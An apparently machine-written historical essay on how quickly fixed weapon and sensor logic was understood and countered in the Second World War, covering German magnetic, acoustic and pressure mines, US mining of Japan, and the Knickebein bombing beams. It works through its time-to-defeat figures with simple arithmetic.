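# How quickly fixed weapon and sensor logic was learned and defeated in past wars

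## What fixed logic is and how to time its defeat

Fixed logic is a rule built into a weapon or sensor that its owner cannot change quickly. For example, a sea mine explodes when the magnetic field around it shifts by a set amount, a bomber follows a radio beam on one frequency, and a missile steers towards the hottest object in view. An opponent who works out the rule can work around it with equipment or tactics called countermeasures, as armed forces have done many times since 1939. Owners have responded with counter-countermeasures, which are changes that restore a system's performance. *Fleet Air Defense* (Hyatt, 1992), an account of this work at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes a typical case in which an aircraft jams a missile's radar guidance and the missile's designers add a mode that steers it towards the jammer.

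Much of the contest belongs to electronic warfare, the struggle over radio, radar and other electromagnetic signals. *Electronic Warfare Systems Test and Evaluation* (Masters, 1981), a textbook for US Navy test pilots, describes techniques that evolve rapidly, each countered within a short time. A short time can mean a night or several years, and histories of the same episode often measure it between different events. Comparing the mines of 1939 with satellite-guided weapons in Ukraine therefore requires dating the same kinds of events for both. So does estimating how long the logic of an autonomous system would last, meaning a weapon or vehicle that selects some of its own actions from sensor data without an operator directing each one.

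### A trigger with one threshold

A device with the simplest fixed logic measures one quantity and fires when it exceeds a set threshold, *T*. The German magnetic mines of 1939 came close to this. Suppose a target gives off a signal of strength *A* that weakens in inverse proportion to distance, as sound pressure in water roughly does. A sensor at distance *r* then receives *A*/*r*, so the device fires at any target closer than *A*/*T*.

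Fixed logic appeals to a device's owner because it needs no operator and behaves the same way every time. That regularity also helps the opponent, who needs only a few observations to predict what the device will do next. A countermeasure that works against one copy works against every other copy with the same threshold, including those already laid or in store. The device also detects its target only through a signal, so anything that produces or removes that signal can control the device.

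Signature reduction lowers *A*. If the target halves its signal, the firing distance also halves. *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, a US Navy analysis of a Second World War torpedo that steered towards propeller noise, reports that the torpedo could home on a ship moving at 7 knots from only about a fifth of the distance possible when the same ship moved at 15 knots. Under the rule above, the ship produced about a fifth as much sound pressure at the lower speed.

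A decoy produces the signal that a weapon or sensor responds to, but away from the real target. Allied escort ships towed noisemakers about 200 yards behind them. Each was several times louder than a ship at the frequencies the torpedo received. Aircraft do the same against radar by dropping chaff, metallic strips or fibres that create false echoes.

Jamming transmits energy that hides or replaces the signal a receiver needs. If a jammer adds a steady 3*T* to whatever the trigger measures, the device fires even with no target present. Its owner can raise the threshold to 4*T*, which restores the old firing distance while the jammer runs. But when the jammer stops, a target can pass safely at a little over a quarter of that distance, so no single fixed threshold suits both conditions. Masters distinguishes this kind of noise jamming from deception jamming, which feeds the receiver a false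 but believable signal, such as a wrong range or speed.

Evasive tactics change the target's movements, not the signal or the device. A ship can stay outside the firing distance or outrun the weapon. Outrunning the acoustic torpedo required a speed of about 20 knots.

Masters also counts destroying or saturating the enemy system as a countermeasure. But bombs will silence a radar whatever rule it follows, so a successful raid is poor evidence about fixed logic. Combinations of countermeasures are harder to classify. Hyatt describes jamming that only made a missile's guidance sluggish and a manoeuvre that the missile could normally follow, which together defeated the missile.

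### Learning the rule

To design any of these answers, the opponent has to find out what the system measures and how it reacts. For a radar-guided weapon, Masters lists twenty characteristics worth establishing, including location, frequency, pulse length, how the radar tracks angle, and the type of fuse in the missile.

Signals intelligence reveals some of them by intercepting the opponent's transmissions. The USAF Test Pilot School's *Electronic Combat Systems* (1989) divides it into communications intelligence, which comes from messages, and electronic intelligence, which comes from other emissions such as radar pulses. It works from a distance and can go on for years in peacetime. Analysts can learn very little from it about a device that does not transmit, such as a mine lying on the seabed.

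Finding a threshold or circuit that never shows up in transmissions usually requires technical exploitation, which means taking apart captured or recovered equipment. The supply of such equipment depends on who is attacking whom. R. V. Jones, who ran scientific intelligence for the British Air Staff, recalled in a 1947 lecture, reprinted as the CIA's *Scientific Intelligence*, that German aircraft crashing in Britain had provided a steady supply of equipment, documents and prisoners. That supply ended when his section turned to the air defences of Germany itself.

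Probing, which means provoking a system to observe how it responds, often with a receiver recording the result, is more dangerous. Late in 1942 the British sent an aircraft to "trail its coat" in front of a German night-fighter to confirm some details of the fighter's radar transmissions. According to Jones, the fighter attacked eleven times and wounded nearly all the crew, but the radio operator kept listening after being hit in the head. Drones later offered a way to probe without a crew. Army Technology describes a plan from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to fly drones over the island with signal generators that made them appear as large as U-2 spy planes. When missile batteries reacted, the drones would relay the signals they received to reconnaissance aircraft. The Americans cancelled the flights at the last minute.

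### Five dates and two intervals

Five dates describe the life of a piece of fixed logic once it meets an opponent.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| First combat use | The owner uses the system against an enemy |
| Correct explanation | The opponent understands the system well enough to design an answer |
| First countermeasure | The opponent tries an answer in the field |
| Effective countermeasure | The answer measurably cuts hits, kills or losses on a useful scale |
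| Owner's repair | The owner makes the countermeasure stop working |

Time to defeat is the period from a weapon or sensor's first use in combat to an effective countermeasure. The exploitation window then lasts until the owner fixes the weakness. For example, a hypothetical navy first lays a mine on 1 March. The enemy works out how it functions on 1 April and tries a sweeping device on 15 April. Shipping losses start to fall on 1 June, and a new fuse makes the sweeping useless on 1 October. The time to defeat is three months (1 March to 1 June), and the exploitation window is four months (1 June to 1 October).

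Writers often use "window" loosely for either interval, which causes trouble, because the owner profits from one and the opponent from the other. (To make matters worse, Window was also the British code name for chaff.)

The middle dates also need to be kept separate. In autumn 1940 Jones's section found out what a German bombing aid called the X Apparatus was, how it worked and which frequencies to jam. The jamming had little effect until almost the end of the year because someone had measured one feature of the signal wrongly, and the mistake was discovered only after careful work on the radio equipment from a crashed bomber. Dating the defeat to the first jamming would make the British look faster than they were. It is a matter of judgement whether they had a correct explanation with one wrong measurement or an explanation that was still incomplete, and other cases raise the same doubt.

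Sometimes a date is missing. If the war ends before any repair, only the minimum length of the exploitation window is known. An owner may also replace a system instead of repairing it. The old system then has no repair date, and the replacement needs five dates of its own.

### Four stages that can overlap

Time to defeat includes the time an opponent needs to notice that something new is causing harm, explain it, develop a countermeasure and distribute it to enough ships, aircraft or units to matter. The US Air Force follows almost the same sequence when it updates the electronic defences of its aircraft. It detects a change, determines the impact, reprograms the defences and fields the update. For *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, a RAND Corporation study, Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues (2023) asked specialists how long the parts of that process take.

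| Part of the process | Best case | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect a signal | 24 hours | Days to months | Years |
| Gather and analyse intelligence on the emitter | Days | 1 month | 6 months |
| Write an update to the aircraft's threat library | Within 1 week | 6 months | The intelligence never turns up |
| Load the update onto aircraft | 48 hours | 72 hours | 18 months, or never |

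Vedula and colleagues took these estimates from interviews and did not time the process themselves. The estimates vary most for collection, partly because nobody can record a radar until its owner switches it on within range of a suitable sensor. Loading is normally quick because the product is a file. In the older cases, building and distribution account for more of the time, because hardware such as a towed noisemaker had to be manufactured and delivered to every escort.

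After a weapon's or sensor's logic has been explained, building a countermeasure often has to wait for a decision. Jones thought wartime intelligence should be judged by whether it persuaded commanders or researchers to take the right countermeasures, and that being correct was only part of this. Time spent waiting for a decision is counted in whichever stage it delays.

The stages can overlap. Suppose noticing takes 2 weeks, explaining 6, building 10 and distributing 8. The table shows when each stage takes place, in weeks after first combat use. In the overlapping cases, building starts 3 weeks before explaining ends, if any explaining is still needed, and distributing starts 4 weeks before building ends.

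| Invented case | Noticing | Explaining | Building | Distributing | Time to defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage after another | 0–2 | 2–8 | 8–18 | 18–26 | 26 weeks |
| Overlapping stages | 0–2 | 2–8 | 5–15 | 11–19 | 19 weeks |
| Noticed and explained before first use | Done | Done | 0–10 | 10–18 | 18 weeks |
| The same, with overlap | Done | Done | 0–10 | 6–14 | 14 weeks |
| Only distribution left | Done | Done | Done | 0–8 | 8 weeks |

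The opponent does 26 weeks of work in every row. A short time to defeat can therefore come from quick work, parallel work or an early start, and the total alone does not show which.

The drawback of overlapping study and building is that the builders begin from a guess. In 1943 British analysts suspected that the German acoustic torpedo picked up very little sound from behind, and planned for two noisemakers towed side by side. The Americans assumed that it picked up sound equally well in all directions and settled on one. Both countries were working on equipment before the torpedo's first use that September, and Allied escorts could tow noisemakers by the end of the year. This was about three months after first use, which itself followed at least eight months of study.

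### Where the clock starts

First combat use is a practical point to start timing from, because somebody usually recorded it and the system begins to do damage then. But timing from first use can leave out a long period of preparation. Jones reported that the Germans found their Y Apparatus, the successor to the X Apparatus, jammed the first time they relied on it to mark targets. The time to defeat was close to zero, but the British had had several months' warning. Jones was describing his own section's success, so his claim should be checked against other accounts, though first use can hide earlier preparation whatever the exact date of the jamming.

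Early knowledge of a weapon does not guarantee a quick countermeasure. American intelligence learned in the summer of 1959 that the Soviet Union was rapidly deploying the SA-2 anti-aircraft missile, and prototype jamming pods for fighters existed from 1960. But most tactical aircraft still had none when the US Air Force lost its first aircraft to the missile over North Vietnam on 24 July 1965. Counting from 1959 instead of that day adds six years to the response time, during which the Air Force knew about the threat but its fighters were not yet under fire from the missile.

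Hyatt advises designers to assume that an enemy will know a system's main characteristics well before it enters service, through technical journals, trade, field tests and other sources. Where that assumption is right, the enemy understands the system before its first combat use, and the time to defeat mostly reflects how fast the enemy can build and distribute a countermeasure and how willing it was to pay for one in peacetime. Each figure for time to defeat is easier to interpret when listed with how long, if at all, the enemy knew about the system beforehand.

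### What counts as effective

A countermeasure is effective when hits, kills or losses fall by a measured amount across a useful number of engagements. A first trial is rarely enough to show this. If a missile hits once in every ten firings on average, and one is fired at each of ten aircraft carrying a new jammer, all ten missiles will miss about 35 per cent of the time even if the jammer does nothing. It would take 29 firings without a hit before the probability of such a run with a useless jammer fell below 5 per cent.

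Larger numbers take time to accumulate, and other things change in the meantime. Losses among American bombers over Germany fell after jamming transmitters came into full use. As the USAF Test Pilot School text recounts, analysts could not prove at the time that the jammers were responsible, because bombing had also destroyed much of the German anti-aircraft equipment, the German air force had almost stopped flying and the weather had changed. Confirmation came after the surrender, when investigators questioned German scientists and radar officers, and the people who had run the radar network estimated that it had worked at about a fifth of its normal effectiveness. Such testimony is weaker than a clean comparison of losses with and without jamming, but it bears directly on the cause. In such cases the effective countermeasure dates from when losses began to fall, even if the proof came later.

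Some records are biased. Ships mostly detected the acoustic torpedoes that hit. A torpedo that chased a noisemaker and ran out of power might leave no trace, so the noisemakers' successes went uncounted.

Owning a countermeasure also does not guarantee that it will work. *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that US-built defences in Ukraine have intercepted Russian missiles carrying countermeasures, and raises the question of whether analysts have been too ready to assume that such devices work.

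Judging whether a countermeasure worked also requires counting losses to other weapons. A ship that slowed to 7 knots was much safer from the acoustic torpedo but considerably more exposed to ordinary ones. Towing a noisemaker restricted an escort's turns, interfered with its sonar and gave the submarine earlier warning of the escort's approach. Hits by acoustic torpedoes could therefore fall without the convoy becoming any safer, and an analyst who counted only those hits would record a success.

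## Sea mines: learning from recovered weapons

Within weeks of the outbreak of war in September 1939, Britain faced a new type of German influence mine, a mine that a ship can set off without touching it. These mines responded to the magnetism of a steel hull. They sent no transmissions to intercept, so the Royal Navy had to infer their fixed logic from its losses or find a mine intact.

### How the magnetic mine fired

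Most older mines floated at the end of a mooring cable and exploded when a hull hit them. Minesweepers cleared them by towing a wire that cut the cable. The magnetic mine lay on the seabed, so it had no cable to cut. *Mine Warfare History and Technology* (Hartmann, 1975) describes its trigger as a magnetic needle balanced on a knife edge. A steel ship distorts the Earth's magnetic field around it. When the vertical part of that field changed by more than a set amount, the needle tipped and fired the charge.

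The Earth's magnetic field varies from place to place, which had spoiled earlier designs. Duncan (1962), in *America's Use of Sea Mines*, describes an American magnetic trigger from the First World War that worked only at the latitude its makers had set it for. It would have fired as soon as it armed if laid 100 or 150 miles too far north or south. The German mine adjusted itself to the local field once it was on the bottom. Pivoted rings kept the mechanism level, and clockwork altered the springs until the magnet lay horizontal. Another device then lowered the magnet gently onto the knife edge, and from then on it responded only to changes in the field.

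To set off such a mine on purpose, sweepers had to know how large a change tipped the needle and in which direction, and they could not learn this by examining a wreck.

### Seven weeks without a specimen

*Minesweeping in the Second World War* (Stanley, 2020), a history by a retired Royal Navy commodore, reports that German submarines began laying mines off Britain's east coast ports on 3 September 1939. On 3 October the cargo ship *Marwari* triggered a mine off Swansea, in a channel that sweepers had already covered many times with cutting wires. Another ship triggered a mine in the same waters the next day, and the Navy concluded that the Germans were using magnetic mines.

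Losses continued after the British learned that the mines were magnetic, and the Port of London could barely stay open. Improvised magnetic sweeps, including one that crews called the "Bosun's Nightmare", set off a few mines. On 13 November a mine sank the destroyer *Blanche* in the Thames Estuary. A week later the trawler *Mastiff* sank there while its crew was trying to recover a magnetic mine. On 21 November mines sank the destroyer *Gipsy* off Harwich and damaged the cruiser *Belfast* so badly that repairs took more than two years.

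Stanley puts merchant losses in this period at four or five ships a day. That rate can only describe the worst days, because Stanley counts a total of 133 ships lost to mines in British waters by the end of April 1940, and four a day would have reached that total in less than five weeks.

On 23 November, by Stanley's dating, watchers at Shoeburyness on the Thames Estuary saw mines dropped by an aircraft lying intact on the mudflats. HMS Vernon, the Navy's mine and torpedo school, sent teams led by Lieutenant Commander Ouvry, who made two of the mines safe the following day. Vernon's specialists and Admiralty scientists could then examine the trigger.

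The Germans had tried to keep their mines from being recovered. NavWeaps, an enthusiasts' reference site, describes an impact fuse on one type of parachute mine that was supposed to blow up the mine 22 seconds after it landed on dry ground or in shallow water. If the Shoeburyness mines carried that fuse, it failed on both.

### What Britain's own magnetic mine was worth

Britain invented the magnetic mine during the First World War, and such mines were used in 1918. The RAND study *Lessons from an Aerial Mining Campaign (Operation "Starvation")* (Sallagar, 1974) says the British were still unprepared in 1939 and had expected ships and submarines, but not aircraft, to lay mines. Hartmann reports more preparation. Before the war, the British had studied magnetic triggers and ways to reduce a ship's magnetic field, and the Navy was testing magnetic sweeps in the Solent in August 1939. But the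 1939 naval budget had cut the money for developing a ship that could set off magnetic mines from a distance.

The earlier work helped the Navy to recognise the weapon almost at once. It could not supply the German settings, which the Navy already knew it would need, but it probably saved time once they were known. HMS *Borde*, a converted coal ship with a 450-ton electromagnet in its bows, began trials on 3 January 1940, less than six weeks after Ouvry's team disarmed the mines. A magnet of that size could hardly have been designed, built and installed in six weeks, so some of the design work must have come earlier.

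German planners did not know about the British research. Hartmann writes that they had assumed the mine would leave Britain helpless for at least a year or two.

### Cancelling the field and imitating it

Degaussing cancels a ship's magnetic field with electric coils fitted around the hull. It is a form of signature reduction, but magnetism weakens faster with distance than sound does. Well away from a ship of magnetic strength *A*, the field falls roughly as *A*/*r*³, so a mine with threshold *T* fires within a distance equal to the cube root of *A*/*T*. Cutting the ship's field by 90 per cent therefore shortens the firing distance by only about 54 per cent. A mine that used to fire at 100 feet would now fire at about 46 feet. The ship would be safe in 80 feet of water but not in a dredged channel 40 feet deep. (Directly under a large hull the field falls less steeply, so these numbers are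 only a guide.)

Every ship at risk needed its own degaussing coils. The United States alone equipped nearly 13,000 ships during the war for about $300 million, or roughly $23,000 each. Duncan thought the Allies had probably spent more on degaussing than Germany spent on all its magnetic mines.

Sweepers took the opposite approach and imitated a ship. *Borde* set off its first mine on 4 January, only 40 yards from its own hull. It set off four more a few days later and then went in for badly needed repairs. Wellington bombers carried a coil 48 feet across, but they flew too fast to navigate accurately enough for sweeping outside narrow, well-marked waters.

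The lasting solution was the LL sweep, a pair of buoyant electric cables towed behind a tug or trawler. One cable ended a short way behind the vessel and the other much further back. Current flowed through the seawater between the two ends and produced a magnetic field like a ship's. A coil would have made a stronger field with less current, but it would have been hard to tow. The towing vessel crossed each mine before the cables did, so it needed very careful degaussing. Hartmann quotes the physicist Francis Bitter, who saw tugs at Liverpool in 1940 dragging what looked like enormous black snakes around the harbour and at first could not understand why.

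Two tugs began trials of the LL sweep off Shoeburyness in January 1940, and in March the Navy decided to fit the sweep to every vessel that could carry it. By the end of April, the Navy's sweepers had cleared 91 magnetic mines in British waters. Mines of all kinds had by then sunk 133 ships totalling 425,000 tons, including 90,000 tons in January.

Losses did fall later. NavWeaps attributes the loss of 534 merchant ships over the whole war to German mines. Subtracting the 133 that Stanley counts for the first eight months leaves about 7 a month for the last five years, down from about 17 a month. The comparison is rough because it combines two compilers' counts and includes contact mines. Germany was also short of magnetic mines, so sweeping cannot explain the whole decline. It had ordered 50,000 but had only about 1,500 available in the spring of 1940.

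March or April 1940 is still the best estimate of when an effective countermeasure became available. By that estimate, magnetic mines were defeated five to eight months after they were first laid, depending on whether that was in early September or shortly before the *Marwari* encountered one. The British found a mine at Shoeburyness seven weeks after that encounter, then took another three to five months to build and distribute the countermeasure.

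The Germans responded quickly. In May 1940 they introduced magnetic mines that could respond to either polarity, so sweepers had to cover each channel a second time with the field reversed. The loss of *Coburn*, a ship like *Borde*, off Le Havre that month also helped them understand how the big electromagnets worked, and such ships became less effective. If the change of polarity counts as the owner's repair, the exploitation window lasted only a month or two. But the change only slowed the LL sweep, and the Navy relied on it until 1945, when the last German magnetic mines were making it worryingly ineffective. If a repair counts only when it makes the sweep ineffective, the window lasted about five years.

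### The acoustic mine of 1940

Another new type of mine appeared in the Thames Estuary in October 1940. German aircraft were switching off their engines as they laid it, and the ships it damaged tended to be moving fast. Both facts suggested that noise triggered it. The Navy advised ships in less than 20 fathoms (120 feet) of water to keep to 9 knots or below, which made them quieter but easier targets for aircraft and submarines.

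By the end of the month the British had recovered a German acoustic mine from the shore at the mouth of the River Ogmore in South Wales. Its trigger used a carbon microphone much like the one in a telephone. The British countered it with the Kango vibrating hammer, which minesweepers mounted in their bows or lowered into the water. Many sweepers had one by the end of the year. Defeating the mine took two to three months.

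A specimen had turned up within weeks this time, and a hammer was much simpler to make and fit than a long cable with its own generator. The Navy also had a fleet of influence sweepers ready to carry it. Stanley reports that the hammer was a success but does not separate losses to acoustic mines from other losses, so the date of the acoustic mine's defeat is less certain than the magnetic mine's. Sweeping was also dangerous. In December the trawler *Courtier* set off four acoustic mines in quick succession, and the last explosion broke the legs of four crew members.

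### Counters, delays and combined triggers

Germany had meanwhile found a way to make its existing mines last longer. In August 1940 mines exploded in the Bristol Channel although nobody had seen any sign of minelaying. HMS *Bushwood*, another ship with an electromagnet, spent four days sweeping Swansea Bay and exploded six mines on a single lap. This probing confirmed the Navy's suspicion that some mines had arming delays and others had ship counters. An arming delay is a clock that keeps a mine inactive for days or weeks after laying. A ship counter lets a set number of ships or sweeps pass before the mine fires. Identical counter settings would explain the six explosions on one lap.

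Mines with varied settings are harder to clear. Suppose a navy lays 100 mines with counters spread evenly from 1 to *N*, so that a mine set to 1 fires on the first sweep and a mine set to *N* on the *N*th. Each sweep explodes one in *N* of the original mines, so the fraction remaining after *k* sweeps is 1 − *k*/*N*, and none are left after *N* sweeps.

A real sweep does not register on every mine. If each sweep registers on any mine with probability *p*, the average fraction of mines remaining after *k* sweeps is 1 − *pk*/*N*, for *k* up to *N*. The table uses counters from 1 to 10.

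| Sweeps completed | Mines left if every sweep registers | Average left if 80 per cent register |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 92 |
| 3 | 70 | 76 |
| 5 | 50 | 60 |
| 9 | 10 | 28 |
| 10 | 0 | 20 |

With perfect sweeping, exactly ten mines explode on each pass from the first to the tenth, so the crew cannot tell from the explosions how much work remains. Worse, after nine sweeps have removed 90 mines, the next ship still meets ten that are ready to fire, as many as it would have met by going first.

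Counters also have a drawback for the minelayer, since without them all 100 mines would be ready for the first ship. The minelayer accepts a smaller threat to each passage in exchange for one that lasts longer. Arming delays add to the sweepers' work because sweeps made before a mine becomes active have no effect on it. With a ten-day delay, a channel swept once a day for ten days would still contain every mine.

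In 1941 Germany began combining acoustic and magnetic triggers in one mine, so a sweeper had to produce both signals together. Stanley writes that these mines endangered even ships with their degaussing switched on, although a combined trigger should in principle be easier to escape, since a ship need only suppress one of the signals. A likely reason is that a second sensor screens out false alarms, which lets designers make the magnetic one more sensitive.

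### A mechanism both sides understood

The pressure mine responded to the brief drop in water pressure beneath a moving ship. Germany developed such a mine in 1943 but first laid it off Normandy on the night of 6–7 June 1944, as the Allied invasion began. NavWeaps attributes the delay to fear that the Allies would capture and copy the mine. The Allies already had their own pressure mine, which they had kept out of use for similar reasons.

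The Allies therefore understood the principle before the Germans laid their first pressure mine, but they still had no effective sweep. The threat significantly slowed the build-up of their forces ashore.

Pressure mines were hard to sweep because imitating the pressure drop under a ship requires moving a great deal of water. A cable can imitate a ship's magnetism and a hammer can imitate its noise, though both are much smaller than a ship. According to Duncan, nobody found a satisfactory way to imitate the pressure drop during the war except by sailing a ship over the mine. Ships could reduce the drop by slowing down, since it shrinks roughly with the square of speed. A ship at half speed produces about a quarter of the drop, but takes twice as long to deliver its cargo.

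Waves as well as ships can set off a mine's pressure sensor. American designers paired theirs with a magnetic sensor so that the mine fired only when the pressure and the magnetic field changed together, which also made it practically impossible to sweep.

| German mine | First use | British explanation | Effective countermeasure | Time to defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic | September or early October 1939 | Late November 1939 | March or April 1940 | 5–8 months |
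| Acoustic | October 1940 | Late October 1940 | By the end of December 1940 | 2–3 months |
| Pressure | 6–7 June 1944 | Principle known beforehand | No satisfactory sweep by the German surrender | More than 11 months |

### Operation Starvation

The United States laid its own pressure mines in Operation Starvation. From 27 March 1945 until the last weeks of the war, B-29 bombers from Tinian, in the Mariana Islands, mined the waters around Japan and Korea to cut off food and raw materials. Their main target was the Shimonoseki Strait, through which most of Japan's remaining shipping passed.

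The campaign opened with magnetic and acoustic mines that the Japanese could already sweep fairly easily. Pressure mines arrived in May, followed by a new acoustic mine that responded only to sounds of 5 to 30 vibrations a second, too low for existing noisemakers to produce. Both new types were always in short supply, and more than half the mines laid in the final phase were still the old types.

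The US Navy made up for this by modifying the mines it already had. A Mine Modification Unit moved to Tinian in April and adjusted arming delays, ship counters, timing and sensitivity. Sallagar cites an estimate that 80 per cent of the mines dropped in these waters were modified in some way in the theatre. The American magnetic triggers of 1945 used a coil instead of a needle. A changing magnetic field produces a voltage in a coil, and designers could make the trigger require two changes in opposite directions within a set interval. A sweep with the wrong timing might then explode a few mines and leave others, with different intervals, active. When the Japanese sent small expendable craft through the minefields, the Americans made the mines less sensitive so that only larger ships would fire them.

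After the war, Japanese naval experts told American interrogators that they had needed as long as one or two months to counter a new type of mine or a modification to an old one. Duncan's account of the campaign fits this. By early June the Japanese had an awkward new magnetic sweep that matched the altered timing. By early July they had another that could set off most of the magnetic mines, and had discovered that a ship moving slowly could pass over a pressure mine. At one or two months each, they could develop only two to four countermeasures in succession during the four-and-a-half-month campaign.

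Accounts of the results agree to within 1 per cent on the number of mines laid, but their figures for shipping differ much more. Duncan gives 12,135 mines, Sallagar 12,053 and Hartmann 12,026. Sallagar's figure covers only mines laid in the target areas, so Duncan's larger figure may include some that fell elsewhere.

| Source | Ships | Tons | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duncan | 670 | About 1.4 million | Merchant ships and warships sunk or damaged, including 239 later repaired |
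| Hartmann | 431 | 900,000 | Ships sunk or damaged beyond repair |
| Sallagar, from the US Strategic Bombing Survey | 293 | 672,000 | Merchant ships sunk or damaged |

The totals from Duncan and Hartmann are compatible, since Duncan's also includes ships that were repaired. Of Duncan's 670 ships, 294 sank and 137 were beyond repair, and these add up to Hartmann's total of 431. The average ship in both counts is about 2,090 tons, so the repaired ships explain the difference in tonnage as well.

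The Survey's count is harder to reconcile with the others. Removing 65 warships from Duncan's total still leaves 605 merchant vessels, about twice as many as the Survey found. Different minimum ship sizes may explain some of the gap. Poor records may explain more of it, since the Japanese burned or lost many of theirs and often blamed torpedoes when they were unsure what had sunk a ship. Sallagar gives only a range, 700,000 to 1.25 million tons sunk or severely damaged. Hartmann's 431 ships is the most useful single figure for permanent losses, but its margin of error is wide. Wartime estimates were less accurate. The bomber command claimed 35 ships and 100,000 tons for its first five weeks of mining, which post-war analysts cut to 18 ships and 31,000 tons.

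Counting only ship losses also leaves out much of the mines' effect, because the Japanese usually held ships in port while sweepers worked, and those ships delivered no cargo while they waited. Cargo entering the main industrial ports fell from over 800,000 tons in March to about 250,000 in July. Bombing and fuel shortages contributed to the fall, and Sallagar concludes that nobody can separate the effect of sinkings from that of delay.

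Captain Kyuzo Tamura, who headed the mine section of the Japanese Navy's technical department, told American interrogators in October 1945 that Germany had shared information about mines but gave no warning of the pressure type. When the Americans used it, he said, "we were caught flat-footed". The Japanese began experimenting with countermeasures immediately, but had great difficulty even identifying the mine as a pressure type. The hobby site WW2DB reproduces the official transcript as *Interrogation Nav 5, Captain Kyuzo Tamura and Commander Binzo Sugita* (1945).

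The American mines had no self-destruct mechanism and often fell on land, where the Japanese recovered examples of every type, so a shortage of specimens was not the main obstacle. Lookouts also watched the mines come down by parachute. Tamura told the Survey that countermeasures research would have taken longer if the Americans had hidden where and when they dropped them.

Japan lacked preparation. Tamura's department had 13 technicians until April 1945, when the number rose to 40. Tamura complained that the scientists and the military had not worked together. The sweeping force eventually reached 349 vessels and 20,000 men, but it was so short of equipment that its channels averaged 200 metres wide instead of the planned 600 to 800. Crews gave up on an area after three attempts, but against counters spread from 1 to 10, even three perfect sweeps would have left 70 per cent of the mines.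 The Japanese estimated that the B-29s had dropped 3,690 mines by the end of July, less than a third of the number the Americans recorded for the campaign.

These shortages make it hard to say how much changing the mines' settings achieved on its own. The Survey found that by the time Japan surrendered, it had fairly effective sweeps for every American mine except the pressure mine and one acoustic type. Duncan writes that the Japanese had learned to sweep even the low-frequency acoustic mine but often had no sweepers where the Americans laid it.

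The clearest comparison comes from the final phase, between 9 July and 5 August. In Japanese ports with well-prepared defences, closures were shorter than in the spring, and Fushiki, on the Sea of Japan, apparently never closed. In Korean ports, where the Japanese had made no such preparations, mines from the same American stocks still stopped traffic for ten days to two weeks.

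## German bombing beams: learning from signals and prisoners

German bombing beams were easier to study from a distance than seabed mines, because anyone in a beam's path with a suitable receiver could hear it. In 1940 and 1941 German bombers used three beam systems, Knickebein ("crooked leg"), X-Gerät and Y-Gerät (the X and Y Apparatus), to find British targets at night or through cloud. R. V. Jones's scientific intelligence section worked out all three. The dates do not fit the popular story that the British defeated each system faster than the one before, and German crews have since cast doubt on how much the jamming achieved.

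### Steering by a steady note

The bombing beams were based on a landing aid that the German company Lorenz developed in the early 1930s. A ground station sends out two narrow beams that overlap slightly. One carries Morse dots and the other Morse dashes, timed so that the dots fill the gaps between the dashes. A pilot hears a steady note in the overlap, dots on one side of it and dashes on the other, and steers toward the steady note.

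Knickebein's steady lane was 0.3 degrees wide, according to the historian Alfred Price, a former RAF electronics officer, in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003). That makes the lane about half a mile wide at 100 miles from the transmitter and a mile wide at 200. One beam gave the crew a direction but not a distance, so a second station laid another beam across the first, and the crew released their bombs where the two lanes crossed.

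German engineers had found in tests that such short radio waves curved slightly and carried about 30 per cent further than expected. Many specialists thought the waves travelled only in straight lines. That would have put much of England out of reach of transmitters in Germany, because the horizon from 20,000 feet is about 175 miles away.

### Knickebein: a landing aid with a second purpose

The first clues reached Jones early in 1940. HistoryNet describes a scrap of paper, found on a downed German airman, that mentioned a "Radio Beacon Knickebein" and a bearing of 315 degrees. Squadron Leader Felkin, an RAF interrogator, asked a captured bomber navigator what Knickebein meant. According to Today I Found Out's *Battle of the Beams* (2024), the navigator was evasive at first but eventually said that it used a beam less than a kilometre wide over the target and was "like X-Gerät", which gave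 the British the name of a second system.

In June the head of the RAF's radio listening service handed Jones a decrypted message that nobody there understood. According to HistoryNet, it placed the "Cleves Knickebein" at 53 degrees 24 minutes north and 1 degree west. Cleves is in western Germany, but the position is in Nottinghamshire. The notes to Jones's lecture in the CIA reprint explain how the message also helped the British work out the frequency range. It linked Knickebein to a bomber formation that flew only Heinkel 111s, and the British already knew what radios those aircraft carried. The receiver had to be the blind-landing set, which covered roughly 28 to 35 megahertz. Engineers who had examined one from a crashed bomber had found it far more sensitive than landing required.

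Because the beam worked with a standard receiver, almost any German bomber crew could follow it without new equipment. The British could also learn which frequencies to search from the receiver in a single crashed bomber.

Jones spent twenty minutes explaining the evidence to Churchill and his advisers. According to an account by the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, he told them that finding the beams would make it possible to jam them or create false ones. Churchill ordered the search to go ahead, though an authority on radio waves nearly stopped it after the briefing by insisting that no such beam could reach England.

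On the night of 21 June an Anson aircraft took off from Wyton, near Cambridge, with a receiver of a type used by American police. According to *The Blitz*, a chapter of the RAF's official history, the crew heard dashes at 30 megahertz, which merged into a continuous note about 20 miles north of Wyton. The lane in which the note was continuous was less than half a mile wide. It ran back towards western Germany and forward across Derby, where Rolls-Royce made aircraft engines. From that night, the British had a correct explanation of the signals.

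The British improvised their first jammers from hospital diathermy sets, which heat body tissue with radio waves, and installed them in vehicles and police stations. They then built a dedicated transmitter called Aspirin, which sent Morse dashes on the German frequencies but was not synchronized with the German signals. A pilot who reached the lane where the tone should have been steady would still hear dashes, and on the far side of the lane he would hear jumbled dots and dashes.

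Aspirin was a weak jammer. It and the German Knickebein transmitter both produced 500 watts, but Aspirin sent its power in all directions, while Knickebein used an aerial 315 feet wide and 100 feet high. At a wavelength of 10 metres, an ideal aerial of that size concentrates power by up to about 370 times. Received power falls with the square of distance, so Aspirin could match the beam only when the bomber was about 19 times closer to Aspirin than to the German station (19 is roughly the square root of 370). If the German station was 200 miles away, the bomber had to be within about 10 miles of the jammer. The beam would weaken further near the horizon, which would have helped the jammer somewhat.

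German bomber crews told Price after the war that they could usually hear Knickebein easily through the jamming. They stopped using it over Britain anyway, because the jamming showed that the British knew where the beams were, and crews feared that night fighters would be waiting along them. The RAF sent a few fighters up and down the beams, but they shot nothing down. *The Blitz* reports that by November German pilots thoroughly distrusted Knickebein, though prisoners said experienced crews could ignore the interference.

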